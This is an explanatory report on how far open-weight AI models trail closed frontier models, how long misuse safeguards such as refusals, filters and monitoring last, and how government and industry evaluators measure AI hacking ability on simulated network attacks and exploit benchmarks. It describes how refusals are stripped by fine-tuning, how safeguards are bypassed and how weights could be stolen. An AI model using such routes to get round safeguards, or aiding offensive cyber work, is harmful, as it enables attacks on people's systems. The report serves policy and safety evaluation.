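# The lag between closed frontier AI models and open-weight equivalents, and how long misuse safeguards last

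## Closed models, open weights and safeguards against misuse

Large AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude reach the public in two ways. Some companies run the model on computers they control and let outsiders send it requests. Others publish the model itself as files that anyone can download and run. The strongest models have so far been of the first kind, and downloadable models of similar ability have followed some months later (roughly two to seven in 2026, depending on the model, the skill and how it is measured). The delay matters for misuse because a company can block requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon while it alone runs the model, but gives up most of its means of doing so once it publishes the model.

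### Weights and levels of access

Downloading a model means downloading its weights. A model turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and the weights are the numbers in that chain that training adjusts until the outputs are useful. The largest models have more than a trillion weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without any connection to the company that trained it.

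The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts model releases into seven levels of access. At the lowest level, outsiders have no access to the model. The next three levels add, in turn, use through an app, calls from programmers' own software, and fine-tuning (further training on examples the customer chooses), while the weights stay with the developer. People usually call all four levels "closed". Here, a closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's own service, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

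"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", which also implies access to the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The difference hardly matters for misuse, since an attacker needs a working model and has little use for the data and code used to train it.

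Licences matter somewhat more, but their effect is limited. Some developers attach very few conditions. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss among those released under permissive terms. Others, including Meta, add acceptable-use policies. A licence is a contract, so the developer can sue a violator it can identify, but the licence does not disable the violator's copy of the model. Lambert adds that courts have not tested many of these terms.

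### What a developer controls, and what it loses

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops users getting harmful help from a model. Closed services can combine several of them because every request and answer passes through the developer's computers. Each request comes from an account, which the developer may have linked to a verified person. A filter can check the request before it reaches the model. If its training worked, the model refuses harmful requests. A second filter can check the answer before the user sees it, and the developer can compare the exchange with the account's other requests that month.

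With a downloaded model the round trip is gone. The request goes from the user to the user's own hardware and back.

| Safeguard | With a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | The training comes with the weights, but users can often undo it |
| Filtering | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to have filters |
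| Monitoring | Staff and software look for patterns of abuse across requests | The developer cannot see private use |
| Identity checks | Only vetted users get the riskiest functions | Anyone with the files gets every function |
| Bans and usage limits | The developer closes or throttles an account | There is no account to close |
| Patching | One fix reaches every user | Users can keep the unpatched version |
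| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Existing copies keep working |

Only the first row describes something in the weights, which is why the durability of refusals gets so much research attention. The rest require users to reach the model through the developer. Few people dispute this list. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gives much the same account. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that publication permanently ends a developer's ability to disrupt misuse, control access and withdraw a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also gives a similar account. This agreement is especially significant because Z.ai, a leading publisher of open-weight models, co-wrote the framework.

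Open-weight models still have some barriers to misuse. Many people use them through a hosting company, which can filter, log and ban just as a closed developer can. However, those controls bind only that host's customers, who can switch hosts or run the model themselves. The largest open-weight models also need substantial hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect direct misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they also describe how a skilled team can strip the safeguards once and republish the model, allowing people who could never have done the work to download the altered version. How much hardware those people then need depends on the model's size.

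### Why publication cannot be reversed

Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot recall them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. It does little against a determined misuser, who can use a copy saved earlier or find one posted elsewhere. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can warn people and publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch, and people who want to misuse the model have the least reason to do so.

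A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are public. This is a reason to test a model before releasing its weights, but it does not settle whether to release them, because waiting deprives researchers and businesses of a model they could have studied, adapted and run privately.

### The lag and the safeguard lifetime

The lag is the time from the first closed model to reach a given level of ability to the first open-weight model to reach it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives an example using a composite score from many tests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, a lag of 64 days after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to score as high.

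The lag is measured from the closed model's public release to the release of the open model's weights, which can come later than the open model's announcement. In July 2026, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was already on AISI's list for testing, but its weights were only promised for the end of the month. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Counting from public release still seems right for a study of misuse by outsiders, who cannot use a private model unless they steal it.

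The backward-looking lag is the age of the closed models that today's best open-weight model matches. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. Anyone deciding how to guard a new closed model needs the forward-looking lag, but only the backward-looking one can be observed so far. AISI measured how far open models trailed closed ones on hacking, and warned that the result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

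The safeguard lifetime is the period in which a dangerous ability is available only behind a closed model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, classifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards, but the safeguard lifetime for that ability ends at the latest when somebody publishes the weights of a model that can do the same.

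It may end sooner. For some dangerous ability, let *C* be the date a closed model first offers it, *O* the date an open-weight model first has it, and *F* the date misusers can reliably get it out of the closed model in spite of the safeguards. Then:

- lag = *O* − *C*
- safeguard lifetime = (the earlier of *O* and *F*) − *C*

Suppose a closed model comes out in January, a reliable way around its safeguards spreads in March, and an open-weight equivalent appears in July. The lag is six months, and the safeguard lifetime is two months. If the open-weight model comes first, there is no safeguard lifetime.

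Safeguards on closed models could fail early. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made their safeguards harder to bypass but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Tse and colleagues note that customer fine-tuning can also override a model's refusals, even when the weights never leave the developer. Theft of the weights would be worse than either, because the thief would have the strongest model without filters or monitoring. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

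The formula oversimplifies when closed safeguards fail. A developer that learns of a trick can often block it and ban the accounts that used it, so a closed safeguard can fail one month and work again the next. It can also fail against experts while still stopping novices. After an open-weight release, the developer can't restore safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded. This is a reason to treat *F* as an approximate date and *O* as an exact one.

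The lag and the lifetime of safeguards can also differ because "similar ability" usually means similar on average, while misuse depends on particular skills. An open-weight model could match the closed frontier overall but be poor at designing a pathogen, or be mediocre overall but good at breaking into networks. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that open-weight models are four months behind on general ability and six to seven months behind on hacking. Results vary far more between individual tests. When Amazon (2026) compared current models, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, ahead of the 75.2 scored by Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, Kimi scored 35.7 and Fable 70.2. Neither test measures a dangerous skill, so neither shows how long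 safeguards last, but the spread is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the lag.

### Who publishes weights and who does not

As of December 2026, the most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the composite score that Raschka uses. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, tops Epoch AI's ranking of open-weight models on hacking. DeepSeek, whose R1 model brought wide attention to Chinese open-weight work in January 2025, has since released V4-Pro.

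Alibaba is harder to classify as open or closed. Its Qwen models have been among the most popular open-weight families, but *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company withheld the weights of its new flagship in November, unlike those of earlier flagships. Alibaba also said that it had removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills. It is unclear whether the next flagship will be open.

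Amazon became the leading open-weight developer in the United States on 1 December 2026 with a model called Ergo, which Raschka ranks below Kimi K3.1 Pro but above every other American open-weight model. OpenAI is notable more for its past releases than for its current standing. It published two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open weights since 2019, and Lambert's timeline of key releases, which runs to August 2026, lists no later releases from the company. Meta, Nvidia and the French company Mistral also publish weights, but their models mostly trail Kimi, Ergo and GLM-5.3 in Amazon's tests, which did not include gpt-oss.

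The strongest models remain closed. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's ranking on 3 December with a score of 368, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo. Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a service, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra. Google keeps its Gemini models closed but publishes a separate family called Gemma. The terms "open" and "closed" describe releases better than companies, because OpenAI, Google and now Alibaba release both kinds of model and keep their strongest ones closed.

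### The dispute over a few months

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much temporary safeguards are worth. Some think they provide little security, because open-weight models will later offer the same dangerous ability permanently and without monitoring, so an attacker who can wait half a year loses almost nothing. They add that legitimate users of closed models meanwhile put up with refusals and identity checks for only temporary protection. Others think the delay is valuable if defenders use it. AISI calls the gap "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. This argument is strongest where defenders can finish useful work before the gap closes, such as repairing a known software flaw, and weaker where protection takes years to build. The sceptical argument depends on attackers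 being patient and on the open-weight equivalent being good enough at the particular task they want it for. Both arguments depend on how long the lag is for the skills that matter, and on what attackers and defenders do during that time.

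## How the lag is measured

Estimates of the lag in general ability for 2026 alone range from about two months to about ten, even though they are based on much the same models. The estimates use different tests and different rules for what counts as catching up, and those choices can double the measured lag.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The most direct method needs only a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks that yields a score) and a record of which models scored what. The lag at a given score, say 50%, is the time between the day the first closed model reaches it and the day the first open-weight model does. Researchers repeat this measurement at 55%, 60% and so on, and on other benchmarks, then average the results.

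OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was the company's first "reasoning" model, meaning that it worked through a problem at length before answering, and the first model from any developer to pass several benchmark thresholds. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its own reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, and R1 passed several of the same thresholds. For each of those, the lag was 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

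A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks used this method, mostly with thresholds five percentage points apart, and produced about 110 gaps. This took considerable judgement, because hardly any benchmark has results for every important model. If the open model that would have passed 60% first was never tested, the lag is measured to a later model and looks too long. The comparison excluded gaps where this seemed likely. It also counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, however many thresholds the pair shared. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and its human supervisors overruled some they thought too strict.

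The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also start from o1-preview, but they average each model's results on tests from the same period and count an open model as caught up once it matches o1-preview's average. R1 fell 12.1 points short on this measure. DeepSeek's updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release, which is twice the lag that the threshold method gives from the same starting point. Both figures are correct, because R1 had reached o1-preview's level on some tests by January, but open models did not match its average until May.

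### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers few skills and goes out of date quickly. Once the best models score near 100%, it no longer distinguishes between them, while older models may score near zero on a benchmark hard enough for this year's models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses these problems by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one number per model. The models need not all have been tested on the same benchmarks.

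The technique, item response theory, comes from education, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model of capability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how fast the score rises around that point. A program finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the scores at once, using models tested on several benchmarks to put the benchmarks on a common scale. If those models regularly do worse on one benchmark than on another, the fit gives the first a higher difficulty and raises the capability estimate of any model tested only on that benchmark to account for it.

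Two benchmarks show the effect of the slope: WeirdML, which contains unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, which contains abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

If one model is tested only on WeirdML and scores 59%, and another is tested only on ARC-AGI and scores 72%, the formula puts both at about 150. In practice, two scores would be too little data, and Epoch lists a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

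The fit ignores release dates and computing power, so the index doesn't assume anything about the lag. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the fit determines the other models' scores. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's "time horizon" when the index launched. The time horizon, measured by the independent evaluator METR, is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. If that relationship still holds, a model with an 8-point lead can handle tasks about three times as long.

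The index's main weakness is that it gives each model a single number. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) concede that one number cannot cleanly capture a model's abilities, and say they chose it mainly for simplicity. In their data on 179 models, Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Such mismatches matter more for assessing misuse, which depends on particular skills, than for ranking general assistants. Lags also differ by skill. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind, close to its figure for hacking.

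### Months and points

On a graph of ability against time, the best closed models and the best open models each form a line that rises in steps. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in points. The two can change independently. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 6.1 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which put Kimi 7.8 points behind OpenAI's best model, although the lag had grown by only three days.

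A gap measured in points also depends heavily on the tests. In October 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its Intelligence Index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the old version, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, on the new version, Kimi scored 46 and Opus 58. The gap had grown from 3 points to 12, though neither model had changed. Stretching or compressing the scale doesn't affect a lag measured in months, because models still reach a given level on the same dates, but replacing the tests can change those dates.

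A wide gap in benchmark scores can close quickly. When Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o1 with Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, o1 led by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 on the hardest section of a mathematics test. DeepSeek published R1, which rivalled o1, about a month after o1's full release.

### Looking back and looking forward

Every completed gap can be assigned to the date it began or the date it ended. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 could count as the lag for September 2024, when the closed model set the mark (the forward-looking choice), or for January 2025, when the open model reached it (the backward-looking choice). This choice determines whether the most recent figures are meaningful.

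Suppose closed models passed four thresholds in January. By September, open models have passed three of them, after gaps of three, four and five months, but not the fourth. The completed gaps average four months. The true average is at least five, because the fourth gap has already lasted eight months. Grouping gaps by the closed model's date and averaging only the completed ones therefore gives a number that is too low. The error is largest for the newest closed models, because most of their gaps are still incomplete.

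Filing each gap under the open model's date avoids this bias. R1 closed a 4.3-month gap in January 2025, and no later release can change that. But this method is slow to show open models falling behind. If a closed model jumped far ahead tomorrow, the new gap would enter the data only when an open model closed it. The method can also make a strong open release look weak. Kimi K2.5 passed a threshold on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of abstract puzzles, that closed models had first passed about ten months earlier. The 17-benchmark comparison therefore recorded a ten-month gap, although the model was less than ten months behind the frontier.

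Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model Meta released in July 2024, shows how much the two views can differ. It matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out, as Time reported that year. But Raschka puts it only 71 days behind at release, which is the age of the closed score it had matched by then. Epoch AI later rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the day. Both lags can be true because the closed frontier had hardly moved in between. Cloutier and colleagues explain that OpenAI spent much of that period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of smarter.

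Forecasters extend past trends to estimate how long open models will take to match current closed ones. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used an Artificial Analysis index to arrive at the date in its title. On that date, Raschka found that the best open model was still 93 days behind. Moonshot's newest model had come out 64 days behind the frontier, compared with 95 for its predecessor.

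### The estimates and why they disagree

Epoch AI has the longest series of estimates. In 2024 Ben Cottier, who led its research on the question, told Time that the best open models were about a year behind. In October 2025 Epoch put the average lag at 3.5 months, which it reported as three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its May 2026 estimate was four months. Much of the apparent fall from a year must come from the change of method, because the October 2025 average covers January 2023 onwards and so includes the period in which the earlier report had found a lag of a year. The rise to four months is well within the October 2025 confidence interval.

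The two later estimates also average different things. For October 2025, Epoch averaged the horizontal distance between the staircases across levels of ability. For May 2026, it averaged across the days from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the best open model then available and looked for the last day on which the best closed model had not been significantly better than that model.

The measured lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up with a past closed leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the reruns. This is a generous test, since a model can lose 19 reruns out of 20 and still count as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag grew from four months to six.

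A day-by-day average also includes the days after an open release, when the best open model is getting older and nobody has published a better one. In Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days at release to 93 days by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. The 93 days measure how dated the open frontier was in December. For safeguard lifetime, the relevant number is the 64-day lag at release.

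The lag measured for a single model can depend on the tests used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index as it stood in June 2026 and puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months. Cloutier and colleagues used newer tests of long tasks, such as programming and web research, and found that GLM-5.2 overtook the older GPT-5.2 after six months.

| Published | Source | What it measures | Lag |
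|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI, in Time | Best open model against top closed models | About 1 year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over levels of ability since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over days in 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| 2026 | 17-benchmark comparison | Thresholds on separate benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
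| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, best open model | 3.4 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Time to match a leading closed model on tests of long tasks | 4.8–6 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, best open model | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Researchers also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new one. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. The halving depends on three data points and on the choice of starting model. Cloutier and colleagues start the latest era with Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. Starting with GPT-5.2, which scored higher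 on their own tests, gives a lag of six months. The lag in the previous era was 8.5 months, so it would have fallen by much less than half.

### Training to the test

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer than they are, because developers may train on the published questions by accident or build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Private benchmarks withhold the questions, or at least the answers. In the 17-benchmark comparison, open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch AI warns that its own four-month figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

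The change to the Artificial Analysis index supports the same conclusion. The company moved 60% of the index to tests with private questions or held-out answers, and the gap quadrupled. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored higher than any other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. But on FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding benchmark released the same day as the new index, no open model scored above 28%, while Opus 5.5 scored 46%. The effect of secrecy can't be isolated, because the company also changed the subjects and difficulty of the tests. Some of the widest gaps were in scientific research tasks and expert-level questions, where open models may simply be weaker.

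The private figures also have problems, which mostly exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run a Chinese developer's open model through another hosting company that promises not to keep data, rather than through the developer's own service. Such hosts sometimes have faults that make a model perform slightly worse. Testers can compare hosts to catch this, but small losses are hard to spot. Closed developers have also had some access to supposedly private material. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and the ARC-AGI organisers have to send their semi-private puzzles through closed developers' services to test those models. If either kind of access raised closed models' scores, those models crossed thresholds too early and the measured lag was too long.

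So the public figure is probably too low and the private one somewhat too high, which would put the general lag in the first half of 2026 at perhaps six to eight months. The lag may be longer in real work. Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though the open-weight Kimi K3 may beat it on their composite score. This is one firm's experience, and part of the reason is the software Anthropic has built around its models. Someone misusing a downloaded model would have to find or build equivalent software.

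### Lucky scores and missing models

Test scores are noisy, and the first model past a threshold is more likely than others to have had a lucky run. This bias would cancel out if testers ran equal numbers of open and closed models, but they usually run more closed ones. That gives closed models more chances of an early lucky crossing and makes the lag look longer. Epoch's 5% rule guards against reading too much into small differences, but it also favours open models, which is why the estimated lag changed by two months when Epoch tightened the rule.

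Missing test results can also lengthen the measured lag. In October 2025 Epoch noted that its estimate of the current gap was probably too large, because recent open models such as gpt-oss-120b did not yet have enough results for an index score. In May 2026 Epoch's data had no index score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had come out a month earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index that included the model and puts it 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap on that record.

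### Closed models held back before release

All of these measures start from a closed model's public release, which can come long after its training ends. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after it finished training the model. Llama 3.1 405B matched it 16 months after that release, or about 23 months after the end of training. They also estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, assuming that its predecessor Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026. Open developers also take time to release a model after training it, so a fair comparison of technical progress would subtract their delay from the closed developer's.

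The safeguard lifetime needs no such correction because it concerns misuse by outsiders, but the delay before release matters for forecasts. If closed developers hold their models back for longer, the measured lag will shrink even if open developers get no faster.

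## The lag in hacking ability

Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Open models catch up faster on short exercises than on attacks that take many steps. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, moved well ahead of the earlier trend, and an open-weight model caught up with them on simulated networks in November. It is less clear whether any open model has caught up at writing exploits, the programs that use a software flaw to break into a system.

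### Short tasks and a simulated break-in

For its July 2026 study, AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It first gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites, and graded each task by the experience a person would need to complete it. Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

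GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. This held at all four levels, although the expert level has only eight tasks. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each open model matched the same closed models when AISI used all 96 of its tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

AISI also ran a much longer test called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had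 not been among the best models at hacking even when it came out. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, but V4-Pro was further behind on this test.

In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI found a lag of six to ten months. Results from its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), roughly agree. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, scored 50.5 on one hacking benchmark and 40.0 on another. Claude Opus 4, released more than five months earlier, scored 66.7 and 46.9.

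The open models were also cheaper. A full run of "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI didn't run the open models on the developers' own services, so actual costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the cost of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

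### Why long attacks take longer to match

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test in which the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models.

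The lag depends on whether a model has to complete the attack once or regularly. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", and Moonshot had promised Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, so the lag for a first completion was under four months. The lag for reliable completion was longer and had not yet ended. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is weak evidence of how often it would succeed, and its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

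A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose all 32 steps must succeed, and each has the same chance of success. A model that succeeds at 98.4% of steps will finish about six runs in ten, while one that succeeds at 93% will finish about one in ten. On a single short task, the two models would look almost equal. This is only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry one. But it shows how an open model can match a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and only a seven-month-old one on a long attack.

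The security company Irregular found the same pattern in its own tests. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved several demanding short tasks and showed technical depth comparable to Opus 4.6. But it completed none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, though it often managed the reconnaissance or an early break-in. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve a CyScenarioBench challenge. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve challenges in early 2026, so an open model followed within months here too. Kimi K3 still solved nothing on Irregular's hardest set, which requires original research into flaws in real systems.

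Irregular attributes the remaining gap mainly to reliability and efficiency over long operations, and less to knowledge of security. AISI is more cautious, because a record of where a model stalled does not show whether it lacked the skill for that step or had lost track of the plan. The difference matters for misuse, because a competent human could more easily help a model that loses track of the plan than one that lacks a rare skill. AISI also has fewer simulated attacks than short tasks, so it treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence.

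### What simulated networks leave out

"The Last Ones" is easier than a real company network in several ways. It has no defenders or security software, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI also deliberately built a route to the target, and the attack starts with the model already inside the network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion about Kimi K3 to attacks on small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems after someone has given the model initial access.

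These omissions make every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company, and they probably exaggerate the danger of the less reliable models most. A model that succeeds one time in ten and can retry freely has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. On a real network, one of the failures might alert the defenders, who could then close the route.

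Human help would have the opposite effect. These tests measure what a model does alone, whereas a criminal group can choose an easy target, use its own tools and step in when the model gets stuck. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on open-weight releases, therefore distinguishes the lag between release dates, which is all these tests measure, from the time a particular attacker needs to obtain an adequate substitute.

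UK AISI and CAISI also tested the American models with their filters and other external safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure the lag, but ordinary customers of those closed models couldn't use all of the ability the tests measured. Kimi K3 had safeguards too, but they did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Most attacks on software require someone to find a weakness and then build an exploit for it. Open models are much closer to the frontier at finding weaknesses than at building exploits.

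The joint assessment of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives each flaw and earns credit for how far it gets through 16 capabilities, which range from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash, through reading and writing the program's memory, to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%.

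The partial credit hides the most important difference, which is in how often the models reached the final stage, running arbitrary code. Kimi K3 did not reach it on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20. An exploit that runs the attacker's code can take over the target, whereas a browser crash is a nuisance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, may explain the weakness.

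Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the best models of July, but closer to those of April. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57.2, so Kimi K3 was about 9 points behind GPT-5.5 and 25 behind Mythos Preview. These gaps are approximate because Kimi K3's score comes from a later assessment, in which GLM-5.2 scored 24 instead of 21.4.

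Open-weight models may have lagged little or not at all behind closed ones at finding flaws. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that companies using the closed model Mythos Preview reported a surge of newly found flaws, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on looking for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited networking tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

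AISLE's result does not show that small models are equal to Mythos Preview, because recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out is easier than finding it among millions of lines. Still, Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, both of which save human time. For an attacker, the lag probably matters more when writing exploits than when finding flaws. But *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 has since built working Firefox exploits from published security fixes.

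### Estimates that combine many tests

Epoch AI also has a hacking version of its capabilities index, the Cyber ECI, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, along with AISI's short tasks and simulated networks. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave GLM-5.3 a score of 160, the highest of any open-weight model. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, from April, scored 162. Epoch AI bases its estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag on these scores. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

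This is a backward-looking figure for mid-October, two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai held back the weights while it finished safety work but released them well before Epoch AI's estimate, so the lag at release was at least a month shorter and within AISI's range.

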